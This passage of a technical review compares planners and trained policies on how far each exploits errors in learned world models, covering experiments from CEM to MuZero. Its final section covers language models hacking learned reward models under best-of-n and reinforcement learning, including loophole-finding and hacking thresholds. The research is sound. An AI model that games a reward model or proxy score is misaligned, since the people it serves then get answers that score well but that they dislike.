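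At $s=-1$ this distance is 18. Five full moves take the agent to $s=-0.375$, where the distance has grown to about 20.5 because the curve first leads away from the goal. The best plan by this measure is to stay still, and replanning produces the same plan every time. From $s=-1$, the planner would have to look 11 moves ahead to find a position with a smaller distance.

The same thing seems to happen with learned models when the goal is far away. Liu and colleagues ran CEM on frozen LeWM models with goals 100 to 150 recorded moves from the start. The planner looked five moves ahead and then replanned. Its success rate averaged 9.2% across four tasks. On Push-T, the agent had almost stopped moving in 100 of 125 failures.

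The researchers then changed only the planner's target. Their method finds a recorded trajectory that starts near the current image and ends near the goal, and uses the image five moves into that recording as the target. The average success rate rose to 59.8%. Two rounds of search toward this nearer target did better on every task than 30 rounds toward the final goal.

A further comparison shows how much the distance score can mislead a choice among good options. Executing the recorded moves from the best-matching trajectory, without any prediction, succeeded 83.0% of the time. Using the model to choose among eight recorded blocks by their distance from the final goal lowered success to 67.0%. Scoring the same blocks against the nearer target raised it to 83.8%. Without this last result, the drop could have been attributed to the model overrating bad moves.

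These goals are much farther away than those in the LePlanner tests, so the results do not directly explain CEM's 34% success rate. But they show that a planner's objective can cause a low success rate, and that a different objective can raise the rate by 50 points without changing the model.

### Does LePlanner exploit the model less?

Unlike a Dreamer-style actor, LePlanner still uses the model when it acts, so a model error can affect it both during training and when it revises a plan. But it produces only four versions of each plan and always returns the last one, whereas CEM repeatedly selects the best of many candidates. An inflated score at decision time is therefore much less likely to determine LePlanner's choice than CEM's.

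LePlanner is also limited in how far it can optimize against the model. On stored examples, the predicted distance from the goal fell from 0.058 for the first plan to 0.015 after three revisions. When Bansal and colleagues let LePlanner continue, the predicted distance fell until the fifth revision and then rose. By contrast, CEM kept finding plans with lower predicted costs in the longer searches on Wall. The limit could protect LePlanner from some of the model's errors, but it also prevents LePlanner from finding better plans with more computation.

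These results don't establish that LePlanner's prediction gap is smaller than CEM's, because Bansal and colleagues compared predicted and actual states for a few of LePlanner's rollouts but none of CEM's. In one TwoRoom rollout, the predicted outcome was worse than the actual one, with the imagined agent getting stuck at the wall while the real agent went through the door and reached the goal.

### Leaving the data without visible harm

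Bansal and colleagues expected that a controller trained through a model might exploit the model's errors outside the training data, so they added a penalty for unfamiliar moves. They fitted a probability distribution to the recorded blocks of moves, given the states before them, and counted a block as off-support if it scored as more unusual than 95% of real blocks. They penalized only off-support blocks, so the controller could choose freely among familiar ones.

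In training with the older objective, removing the penalty raised the share of off-support blocks from 18.7% to 65.2%. With replanning after every block, the success rate was 50% without the penalty and 52% with it, a difference of one episode.

The first of these results bears on Millidge's argument that trained networks tend to stay close to the behavior they learned from. Without a penalty, this controller strayed from its data because its training rewarded plans that the model rated highly rather than plans that resembled the recordings. The penalty had a large effect even though it contributed only about 1% of the training loss. Even with the penalty, the controller left the support almost four times as often as the recordings did.

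The success rates suggest that unfamiliar moves do not necessarily exploit errors in the model. The model may predict them well enough, or overrate them without changing which plan it ranks highest. The penalty's distribution also only roughly indicates where the model is accurate.

But the test could easily have missed some harm. About half of the episodes already failed under the older objective, so any harm from unfamiliar moves would not have shown up as new failures in those episodes. The agent also observed its state after every block, which let it correct small errors. Bansal and colleagues did not report the same test with whole plans or with the final objective, under which the controller succeeded often enough for new failures to show.

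### Four controllers on sixteen scenes

Chen independently tested the released LePlanner on 16 Push-T scenes, alongside two conventional planners and a small trained updater. All four used the same LeWM model, replanned after every five moves and had at most 50 moves per scene.

| Controller | Scenes solved | Total planning time |
|---|---|---|
| iCEM, a variant of CEM | 2 of 16 | 49.3 s |
| Gradient planner | 7 of 16 | 218.4 s |
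| Trained updater | 8 of 16 | 59.1 s |
| LePlanner | 16 of 16 | 5.7 s |

LePlanner's lead is again large, but the three less successful controllers all minimized the distance at the end of the plan and replanned on the schedule that seems to make this objective fail, while LePlanner had been trained to arrive on time. The controllers also differed in training data, starting plans and size (the updater had 1,505 parameters and LePlanner had 6.8 million). The iCEM planner scored only about 500 sequences per decision, compared with 9,000 in LeWM's standard setting. Chen did not use the 16 scenes to choose settings, but could not rule out that the public models had been trained on them.

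The updater and the gradient planner are better matched, because both followed gradients through the model toward the same objective. The updater had learned how to turn those gradients into changes to the plan, while the gradient planner used a standard optimization rule. The updater solved 8 scenes and the gradient planner solved 7. In an earlier set of 216 tests, covering 24 scenes, three related models and three horizons, the updater solved 140 and the gradient planner 132. The 95% interval for the difference in success rate runs from −6.5 to 13.9 percentage points, so either could be better.

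The updater needs the model at every decision, so it is not an actor, but the results suggest that replacing a hand-written search rule with a learned one makes little difference to success if the objective stays the same. The results do not show which rule exploits the model more, because two controllers can solve the same number of scenes and still have very different prediction gaps.

### A policy cloned from the recordings

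A trained policy can entirely avoid exploiting the model's errors if it is trained without the model's predictions. *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* compares such a policy with CEM on frozen LeWM models. The policy uses the model's encoder, which turns images into numerical features, but never its predictor. It learned to reproduce the recorded move from the features of the current image, the features of a later image in the same recording, and the number of steps between them. In the tests, the goal image takes the place of the later image.

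| Task | Cloned policy | CEM |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 100.0% | 84.0% |
| Push-T | 84.2% | 82.5% |
| Cube | 98.7% | 67.0% |
| Reacher | 99.7% | 70.3% |

These are averages over three runs of 200 episodes each. In a second test with 50 episodes per run, CEM scored slightly higher on Push-T, with 89.3% against 84.7%.

The cloned policy's success on Cube and Reacher shows that the encoder retains enough information to solve most of these tasks. CEM must therefore have failed many episodes because of the predictor, the objective, the search or the way it executed its plans, so exploitation of the model's errors is one of several possible explanations.

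The policy received a new observation before every move, while CEM committed to 25 moves at a time and observed the state only twice in a 50-move episode. On TwoRoom, the policy's outputs explained only 20% of the variation in the recorded moves, yet it reached every goal, apparently because it could correct itself at each step. The policy also received the number of moves remaining, which CEM did not.

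Letting CEM replan more often would make the schedules more similar, but in the LePlanner results, more frequent replanning reduced CEM's success on Push-T from 90% to 34%. A fair test would have to change CEM's objective along with its schedule.

The cloned policy's protection depends on having recordings of good behavior. It succeeded 40.5% of the time with 1% of the Push-T recordings and 85.0% of the time with all of them. Its success rate also fell from 94.0% when the goal was 5 recorded steps away to 70.0% at 50 steps. An actor trained in a learned model could in principle improve on the recordings, but it would then be exposed to the model's errors.

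### New tasks and new mazes

*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares a planner that searches a learned model with five policies trained directly on recordings, in cases where good recordings are not available or the task changes. The policies don't use the model, so the comparison tests how well planners and policies generalize rather than how much they exploit errors in the model.

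With plentiful recordings of a two-room task, the planner succeeded 79.6% of the time and the five policies between 86.0% and 100%. Without any recordings in which the agent passed through the door, the planner's success rate fell to 34.4% and those of four policies to between 8.4% and 26.3%. The fifth policy, HILP, still succeeded every time. HILP learns a feature space in which the distance between two states reflects the number of steps between them, and a policy that can move in any direction in that space.

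Relying on bad predictions at the door would explain the planner's drop in success rate, but this would count as exploitation only if the model overrated bad paths. The success rates don't show whether it did that or failed to recognize good paths.

The planner did better when Sobal and colleagues changed the task from reaching a goal to avoiding a pursuer. They only had to reverse the sign of the planner's cost, so that it maximized the predicted distance. HILP could also reverse its direction, but it evaded the pursuer less well. The researchers did not test the other four policies, which could only approach a specified state.

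The planner also did best in unfamiliar mazes. After training on only five layouts, it reliably reached goals in new ones, while the policies mostly failed. All the methods had reached at least 97% success in a single fixed maze, so the policies' difficulty was with new layouts.

In a new maze, the model has to predict the effects of walls in places where it has never seen them, so it presumably makes more errors that a planner can exploit than it does in a familiar maze. The planner still outperformed policies that could not exploit the model at all. Any exploitation therefore hurt the planner's performance less than poor generalization hurt the policies'.

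The objective may have helped Sobal and colleagues' planner. It added up the predicted distance to the goal over every step of the plan, whereas LeWM's objective counts only the last step. Arriving later therefore gives a plan a worse score, so frequent replanning need not lead the agent to postpone its arrival. In the two-room task, the planner replanned after every move. The study used only simple navigation tasks, and its planner took about 100 times as long as the policies.

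### What a decisive experiment would measure

PlaNet searched for action sequences at every decision, while its successor, the first Dreamer, trained an actor and a critic on imagined rollouts. Dreamer replaced the search with the actor and also changed the objective by adding the critic, so comparing the two systems does not show which method exploits model errors more.

Some newer studies use both methods, but separately. In *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models*, Li, Park and colleagues (2026) planned with CEM in Flappy Bird and reached 100 pipes in all ten test games. For Atari Boxing, they trained an actor in imagination, and it improved on the cloned policy it started from in all three runs. They trained a separate model for each game.

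*Amortized Feedback Planning* (Huh, 2026) comes closer to the needed comparison. Huh trains a policy inside a fitted model, uses the model's derivatives to improve its actions, and stores the result as a new policy. The study separates the cost predicted by the fitted model from the cost in the system that generated the data. On a thrust-control task, the stored policies' costs were within 0.13% to 0.53% of those of a planner that replans from each new observation. This suggests that a trained policy can do almost as well as a planner on a small, structured problem. But the theoretical guarantees apply only to the fitted model, so a policy that improves there may still get worse in the real system.

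To compare exploitation directly, an experimenter could freeze one model and train an actor inside it to minimize the summed distance from the goal over 25 moves. CEM would then minimize the same sum over the same horizon, from starting states that the actor had not seen. The planner should also search well, because an experimenter using standard CEM could mistake a poor search for exploitation. Yin and colleagues give an example in which changing how CEM samples its moves turns a failure into a success with the same model, objective and search budget.

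The main addition would be to measure, for both the actor and CEM, the gap between the return the model predicts and the return obtained in the simulator. From each starting state, the actor would choose 25 moves inside the model, and the experimenter would record the predicted return. The simulator would then execute exactly those moves without giving the actor new observations. CEM's plan would go through the same test, so neither would have the advantage of observing more often.

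Repeating the measurement after different numbers of search rounds and training steps would also give the exploitation loss. The tests would need more episodes than most of the tests above used, because at a success rate of 50% the standard error is about 7 percentage points with 50 episodes and about 2 with 500.

Researchers could also check whether planners and trained policies find the same model errors. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) deliberately use reinforcement learning to find policies that earn falsely high returns in their model, then run those policies on a real robot to collect corrective data. Running a planner on the model before each correction would show whether the planner finds errors that the policies miss.

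The uncorrected model of Wall, which halves the effect of every move, would be a good place to start because its main flaw is known. Averaging over many states may protect an actor only from errors that vary between states. If so, an actor trained in that model should learn to make oversized moves, as CEM did, and its prediction gap should shrink when it trains in the corrected model.

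## Agents that add search to a trained policy

Many agents use a policy and a planner together. The policy proposes a plan, a search in the learned model tries to improve it, and the agent executes the result. The policy may then learn from what the search found. On Wall, a policy that usually heads for the door could give CEM an initial path, which CEM would only have to adjust. This design could be worse than either method alone, because each search can find new errors in the model and the policy can learn to repeat them. It could also be better if the policy keeps the search near behavior that the model predicts well.

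MuZero, an agent for board games and Atari games, is the best-known example. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible futures by simulating one path after another. At each branch, the search tries the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,\pi(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}.$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the estimated return, $N(a)$ is how often the search has tried the action, $N$ is the total number of tries at that branch, and $c$ is about 1.25. The policy prior, $\pi(a)$, is the probability that the trained policy gives the action. After 50 tries, an untested action gets a bonus of 4.4 if its prior is 50% and 0.09 if its prior is 1%. The search therefore concentrates on actions with high priors. But the bonus for untested actions keeps growing, so a long enough search tries the others too.

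Other agents constrain the search less. In *PILOT* (2026), a planner for robot arms, the policy supplies only the average of CEM's first distribution. The model's predictions then determine how far CEM moves from that average.

### What search and the policy each contribute

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) tests MuZero with search removed from different parts of the agent on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and a small version of Go. The paper scales scores so that an untrained policy gets 0% and the full agent gets 100%.

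| Where the agent used full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looked one step ahead in training) | 46.7% |
| Only to compute what the policy should learn | 68.5% |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both purposes during training | 90.3% |
| For both, and to choose actions after training | 100% |

By the end of training, the policy had most of the benefit of search without needing to search. Searching after training helped a lot only in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum.

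Training with deeper search trees produced stronger policies in Go, Acrobot, Ms. Pacman and the puzzle game Sokoban, but weaker ones in Minipacman, a simplified maze game. Looking two steps ahead was enough for reasonable results even in Go and Sokoban. As in the experiments on longer search, a larger budget also lowered scores in some cases. The trained agents' median score was 4.7 points lower with 625 simulations per decision than with their usual number, which was several times smaller.

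Removing the policy can lower success more than removing the search. *Fast-JEPA* (2026) reports 96.3% success for a planner that refines a learned proposal. Success fell to 93.8% when the agent executed the proposal without refinement, and to 68.2% when the planner searched without a proposal on the same budget.

The earlier *Exploring Model-based Planning with Policy Networks* (Wang and Ba, 2019) shows that how the search uses the policy also matters. It added a policy to PETS, a CEM planner that uses an ensemble of models, in two ways. In one version, the policy proposed the action sequence and CEM adjusted the actions. In the other, CEM adjusted the policy's weights, so every candidate plan was one that a slightly altered policy would produce. On a simulated running cheetah, PETS scored 4,204, the version that adjusted actions scored 4,651, and the version that adjusted weights scored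 12,228, though this last score varied widely between the four training runs (standard deviation 5,653).

Adding candidates helped only the version that adjusted the policy's weights. Wang and Ba attribute this to the shape of the predicted reward, which varied smoothly with the weights but had many isolated peaks when they plotted it against the actions. Adjusting weights also restricts the planner to behavior that a policy can produce, which might have kept it away from the model's errors. The scores alone are compatible with both explanations.

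### Policies that depend on the planner

The policies in these agents are not always good enough to act alone. Wang and Ba trained their policies to reproduce the planner's choices, but on two walking tasks, Ant and Walker2D, the policies performed almost randomly without the planner.

Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Model-Based Planning and Planner Amortization for Continuous Control*, found a related problem in policies trained by reinforcement learning. Their planner chose half of the actions during training, and the policy learned from the resulting experience. On tasks in which a simulated robot had to reach a series of target poses, the agent with the planner earned much more reward than a comparable agent that never planned, but its policy alone did only about as well as the agent that never planned. Byravan and colleagues suspected that the planner's behavior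 differed too much from the policy's. When they also trained the policy to imitate the recorded actions, it did well without the planner.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, traced a similar problem to the critic in TD-MPC2. The critic is supposed to estimate the policy's returns, but it learns from data the planner collected. If the critic overrates an action that the policy favors and the planner avoids, the agent may never try that action and so never discover the mistake. An agent without a planner would try it and learn its real value.

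They compared the critic's estimates with the returns the policy actually earned.

| Task | Numbers in each action | Critic's overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid on a slide | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid running | 61 | 2,159% |

These errors affect the planner because it adds the critic's estimate to the end of every plan. Lin and colleagues show that planning $H$ steps ahead reduces the planner's reliance on the critic by a factor of at least $\gamma^{H-1}$, compared with an agent that takes the action with the highest critic estimate. The reduction can be small, since this factor is 0.98 for a three-step plan with a discount $\gamma$ of 0.99.

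Their remedy changes how the policy trains and leaves the planner alone. The policy maximizes

$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[\,Q(s,a) - \alpha\log\pi(a\mid s) + \beta\log\mu(a\mid s)\,\big],$$

where $Q$ is the critic's estimate and $\mu$ is the distribution of actions that the planner was considering when the agent recorded the experience. The $\alpha$ term keeps the policy's choices varied. The $\beta$ term penalizes actions that the planner would rarely have taken, so training asks the critic about fewer actions for which it has no data.

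The constraint greatly reduced the overestimates on all four tasks. It more than doubled TD-MPC2's average return across the humanoid tasks but raised it only slightly on seven easier tasks. A policy that only imitated the planner, without trying to maximize the critic's estimate, did nearly as well on the two tasks where Lin and colleagues tried it. This suggests that most of the benefit came from keeping the policy close to the recorded actions.

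The overestimates are prediction gaps, but they come from the critic, not from the model's predictions of what happens next. The planner also improves the critic in the states it visits. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a test of TD-MPC2's critic on actions chosen by a much stronger policy. A critic trained without a planner greatly underestimated the value of these actions and gave nearly the same value to every episode. A critic trained with the planner also underestimated them, but by much less. Even an accurate critic would probably underestimate because, as *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) points out, it values the future as if the weaker policy would take over at the end of the plan, when in fact the planner will continue. A later method, *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026), therefore keeps the constraint on the policy but also changes what the critic learns and how the planner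 values the end of a plan.

### A threshold for overriding the policy

An agent can also keep its policy in charge and let the planner overrule it only when the plan looks clearly better. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Second Thoughts*, built such a rule for an agent that trains in imagination as Dreamer does. The planner searches for a plan, and the agent then simulates both the plan and the actor's own action sequence four more times. The model's predictions are partly random, so the same sequence earns a different return each time. If $\bar G_{\text{plan}}$ and $\bar G_\pi$ are the average returns and $s_\pi$ is the standard deviation of the actor's returns, the agent executes the first planned action only if

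$$\bar G_{\text{plan}} - \bar G_\pi > \kappa\, s_\pi, \qquad \kappa = 2.$$

If the actor's sequence earns 50 on average with a standard deviation of 3, the agent follows the plan only if the plan averages more than 56. Otherwise, it follows the actor.

The additional simulations reduce the optimizer's curse because new random draws remove any luck in the winning score, but they do not remove a mistake that the model makes every time. If a model of Wall always predicts that an agent that clips the door frame will slide through, a plan that relies on this mistake keeps its false advantage in every simulation and passes the test. With a fully deterministic model, $s_\pi$ would be zero, so the agent would accept any plan with a higher predicted return.

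Tran and Yu tested the rule on three tasks that require precise manipulation by a robot arm. The planner was available for 97% of the training steps both with and without the rule. They switched the planner off after training, so all the success rates below are for the actor alone.

| How the actor trained | Hand-insert | Assembly | Disassemble | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base agent, without planning | 13% | 0% | 12% | 8% |
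| With every planned action executed | 53% | 29% | 14% | 32% |
| With the acceptance rule | 49% | 75% | 35% | 53% |

Even indiscriminate planning helped the actor learn. Adding the rule helped further on two tasks, and most of the gain in the average came from assembly. Both planning agents also used an exploration bonus that the base agent lacked, but an agent with an exploration bonus and no planner averaged only 6%.

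These scores measure how useful the planner's experience was for training, so they are only indirect evidence about exploitation. Tran and Yu also compared planned and unplanned actions from identical simulator states. The model predicted that the plan would beat the actor in 91% of decisions, and the plan did strictly better in about a third. Some of the rest were ties, so this doesn't mean that most plans did harm. The rule accepted 47% of plans. Plans with a larger predicted advantage relative to $s_\pi$ were more often better in the simulator, but even among the top tenth only 42% were.

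In a longer comparison, the agent could use the planner for 50 steps from each of 1,800 states. The actor alone would have failed from 1,054 and succeeded from the other 746. Executing every plan turned 25 of the failures into successes and 31 of the successes into failures, a net loss of 6 successes. With the rule, the agent turned 44 failures into successes and 13 successes into failures, a net gain of 31. Without the rule, the planner's choices were thus slightly worse than the trained policy's, although they had usually scored higher under the model.

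*Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restricts the planner even more. A monitor estimates whether a robot policy is still making progress, and the planner takes over briefly only when progress stops. The planner then uses CEM to search around the policy's action, trying variations that resemble recorded movements. The success rate rose from 72.6% to 81.5% on ten simulated tasks and from 40% to 60% on a real robot. Crosby and colleagues say that this kind of search reduces exploitation of the model but does not eliminate it.

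### Restraint or efficiency

A policy could improve a planner's results just by making its search more efficient. A planner with limited computation does better if it uses that computation on promising plans. *Benchmarking Generative Trajectory Models for Active-Inference Control* (Li, Jafari and Matta, 2026) points out that even perfect scoring cannot select an action that was never proposed. The policy could also keep the search within the range of the model's training data, because the model learned from actions that the agent executed, and these are mostly actions that the policy favors.

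Experiments can distinguish these explanations by replacing the learned model with the true simulator, which has no errors to exploit. If the policy only reduces the amount of search needed, it should help about as much with the simulator as with the learned model, and searching longer should make up for removing it. If the policy also keeps the search within the model's training distribution, it should help more with the learned model, and searching longer should not make up for removing it.

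*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared search with and without the policy prior, in both the learned model and the true one, on Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. It replaced the critic's estimates with simulated continuations so that the critic's errors could not affect the result. With the true model, the advantage of using the prior shrank quickly as the search grew longer. With the learned model, the advantage did not shrink in the same way, and it was larger than with the true model on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not on Breakout. Search in the learned model without the prior failed completely on Lunar Lander and Breakout.

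He et al. also found that, on all three tasks, the model predicted returns less accurately for action sequences that the agent was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole, the policy prior led the search to sequences whose returns the model predicted more accurately. This is the clearest evidence that a policy keeps search within the range of the model's training data. However, He et al. measured only the size of the errors, not their direction, so some of the failures without the prior may have come from underrating good plans rather than overrating bad ones.

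Byravan and colleagues ran a similar comparison with CEM. The planner's proposals were either random or came from a policy trained to imitate a successful agent. The policy had learned how the robot usually moves but had no information about which task it was performing. These are the returns for a four-legged robot walking forward, where a near-optimal agent scores about 1,580.

| Model | Random proposals | Learned proposals | Gain |
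|---|---|---|---|
| True simulator | 780 | 1,291 | 511 |
| Learned model | 280 | 1,222 | 942 |

The gain of 511 with the simulator must come from efficiency, because there were no model errors to avoid. The gain was nearly twice as large with the learned model, as one would expect if the proposals also kept the planner within the support. Some of the difference could be because the planner with the simulator started closer to the maximum and had less room to improve. The gain was larger with the learned model in all eight combinations of robot, walking direction and search method, though only slightly in one of them. On the harder target-pose tasks, the gain was about the same with both models.

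The results in *pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026) point toward efficiency. Pandya trained a small model on demonstrations of Push-T and compared starting each search from the policy's current proposal with starting it from what remained of the previous plan. Pandya also trained a better version of the model on both the demonstrations and simulated departures from them. The table shows the largest share of the target that the block covered during an episode.

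| Model | Start from the policy | Start from the previous plan | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 43.8% | 21.3% | 22.5 |
| With simulated departures | 78.4% | 51.1% | 27.3 |
| True simulator | 89.9% | 49.4% | 40.5 |

The policy's advantage grew as the model improved. It should have shrunk if the policy helped mainly by steering the search away from model errors. The test does not rule out such steering, because the policy's proposal was among the 256 candidates in both searches and so influenced both.

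Pandya's results also show that keeping the search close to the policy can be a weak restraint. With the model trained only on demonstrations, the policy covered 72.1% of the target without search, but searching among small variations of its proposal lowered this to 43.8%. The model had no examples of actions other than the demonstrators' and ranked the variations poorly. With the better model, coverage rose by 12.2 points when the simulator's scores replaced the learned ones, with the learned proposals unchanged.

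The policy can also guide a search toward actions whose values the critic estimates accurately. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's policy-guided search with one that expands every action, and performance collapsed even with the true simulator. With the simulator, the critic was the only learned part of the search, so they attribute the collapse to errors in its values for actions that the policy rarely takes. They also tested the guided search on unfamiliar mazes. With the learned model, it improved results slightly up to 125 simulations and then made them sharply worse. With the true simulator, performance did not start to fall until 3,125 simulations. The policy's guidance delayed the harm from errors in the model and the critic but did not prevent it in long searches.

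Both explanations therefore seem to be right, and efficiency alone can't easily explain He and colleagues' results. How much a policy restrains the search should depend on how it was trained. MuZero executes the actions its search selects, so its model soon has data on them, and its policy learns to favor the same actions. A frozen model isn't updated with real data on the actions that a policy trained inside it learns to favor. The controller that Bansal and colleagues trained without a support penalty usually left the support, and a planner that started from its proposals would also begin its search outside the support.

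## The same contrast with learned reward models

Developers of language models face a similar choice between search and training. A reward model learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs of answers. Best-of-n samples n answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score, so it searches for every prompt. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, so that one sample per prompt is enough. Both methods optimize against the same learned scores and can settle on answers that score well but that people dislike.

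In this setting, the next state is the text so far plus the next word, so no dynamics are learned and prediction errors don't build up from step to step. The reward model usually scores each finished answer once.

The starting policy also limits what best-of-n can find. If the language model gives an answer with probability $p$, that answer appears among $n$ samples with probability at most $np$. With 1,000 samples, an exploit with a probability of one in a million would turn up in at most one search in a thousand. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Once training has sampled the exploit and rewarded it, further training can make it the usual answer.

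### A reward model in place of people

Measuring how much people like heavily optimized answers takes many human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models on 90% of these labels, optimized a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy score corresponds to predicted return and the gold score to real return.

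With both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, the gold score first rose and later fell. Gao and colleagues plotted it against the KL divergence from the starting policy. This is the average, over the optimized policy's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the fitted curves are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d),$$

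where each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which depend on the proxy model. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to the starting score at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to the starting score at about 2.7 times that distance, so its decline is more gradual. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

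A short calculation gives the divergence of best-of-n. Rank all possible answers by proxy score, and let $u$ be an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, while the best of $n$ samples has density $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence is the average logarithm of this density, $\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb E[\log u]$. For the best of $n$, the average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$, so the divergence is

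$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n = 1{,}000$ this is $6.91 - 1.00 = 5.91$ nats, and $d$ is 2.43. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and its predictions held up when they tested it on searches with up to 60,000 samples. At 60,000 samples the divergence is 10.0 nats and $d$ is 3.16, so sixty times as many samples increase $d$ by only 30%. The formula assumes that no two samples tie. Since a language model can give the same answer twice, *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats the formula as an upper bound on the divergence.

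### The yardstick decides which method looks worse

Best-of-n needed much less divergence than reinforcement learning to improve the gold score, and its score also began to fall at a lower divergence. Past best-of-n's peak, its gold score could therefore be falling while the trained policy's score at the same divergence was still rising.

Gao and colleagues warn against comparing methods this way. Best-of-n draws every sample from the starting policy, whereas each training update starts from the previous policy. During training, divergence from the starting policy grew roughly with the square of the number of updates. Some of that divergence may be unrelated to reward. For example, a drift toward different wording can increase divergence without changing either score.

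At equal proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike. The trained policy at first had a lower gold score, and so a larger prediction gap, but it later reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-n.

At the settings people ordinarily use, the methods can differ greatly in how far they optimize, and Gao and colleagues did not compare them at those settings. The best-of-n tests in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) stop at 405 samples, or 5 nats from the starting policy. A training run can move much further unless its designers stop it or penalize divergence. In Gao and colleagues' runs, a penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. In practice, training could therefore exploit a reward model more than best-of-n does simply because it optimizes further.

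*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n, using the same number of sampled answers, in simulated rule systems with known loopholes. Reinforcement learning found 61% of the loopholes and best-of-n found 54%. The training runs also received a growing list of loopholes that were already closed, which best-of-n did not. That list alone doesn't explain the difference, because a model that received it without being trained found only 43%.

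Reinforcement learning and best-of-n would differ much less if training reached its theoretical optimum. For an objective that rewards proxy score $\hat r$ and penalizes divergence, the best policy gives an answer $y$ a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{\lambda \hat r(y)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and a larger $\lambda$ means a weaker penalty. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, show that best-of-n comes very close to this policy if it draws $n$ at random from a Poisson distribution (plus one, so that there is always a sample). When the proxy score is an answer's percentile, the two differ by at most 0.007 nats of divergence at the same average score.

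*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) compared ordinary best-of-n with the same ideal policy, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 8,192 answers per prompt. For both methods, the highest gold score grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. With the smallest proxy, this relation accounted for 99% of the variation for each method. Aouad and colleagues reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, so the differences that Gao and colleagues found probably come from how training proceeds rather than from the objective. This agrees with the earlier theoretical result that an unrestricted actor exploits the same errors as an exhaustive planner.

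### When more samples make best-of-n worse

A reward model can be accurate on average and still fail under best-of-n. Suppose it wrongly gives its highest score to one answer in 10,000 and scores all the others correctly. The error would barely change its result on an ordinary accuracy test. Best-of-100 would return such an answer about 1% of the time, but best-of-10,000 would do so about 63% of the time.

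*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-n can degrade like this once $n$ passes a threshold. How well it can do before then depends on the reward model's average error and on coverage, which is how much probability the starting policy gives to good answers. Coverage matters because the search must be longer when good answers are rare, and a longer search also finds more of the reward model's rare errors. In tests on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, accuracy first rose with $n$ and then fell.

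Huang and colleagues also present a search method whose guarantee does not weaken as $n$ grows. It accepts or rejects samples to limit how much probability can shift to answers that the starting policy rarely gives. Past a certain point, more samples no longer change the proxy score or accuracy. Best-of-n is exposed to this kind of degradation because it always returns the top-scoring answer, and a method that searches separately for each prompt can avoid it.

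Khalaf and colleagues use the term "hacking threshold" for the point where true reward starts to fall while proxy reward and divergence keep rising. They state a theorem that true reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction as $n$ grows or changes direction exactly once. It could therefore rise and then fall, as is usual, or it could rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then recover.

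The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers between the 90th and 95th percentiles of proxy score and between the 99.9th and 99.95th, and 0 for all others. The average true reward is then 0.26 for best-of-10, 0.05 for best-of-100 and 0.24 for best-of-1,000, and it falls again after that. The conclusion holds if true quality changes direction only once as the proxy score increases, which may be a reasonable approximation for averages over many prompts. HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm for finding the threshold, needs the true rewards of a sample of answers, so someone has to judge those answers before it can choose $n$.

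### Errors that differ between prompts and errors that recur

In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) used the same faulty scorer for search and for training. The scorer was a program that checked answers to GSM8K problems, and Hou either reversed some of its verdicts at random or had it check only the format of the answer. The table shows how much of the improvement from a correct scorer each method kept when the scorer was faulty. The two figures for reinforcement learning come from two runs.

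| Checker | Best-of-32 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 57% | 91% and 106% |
| 30% of verdicts reversed | 14% | 61% and 83% |
| Format only | about 1% | 30% and 16% |

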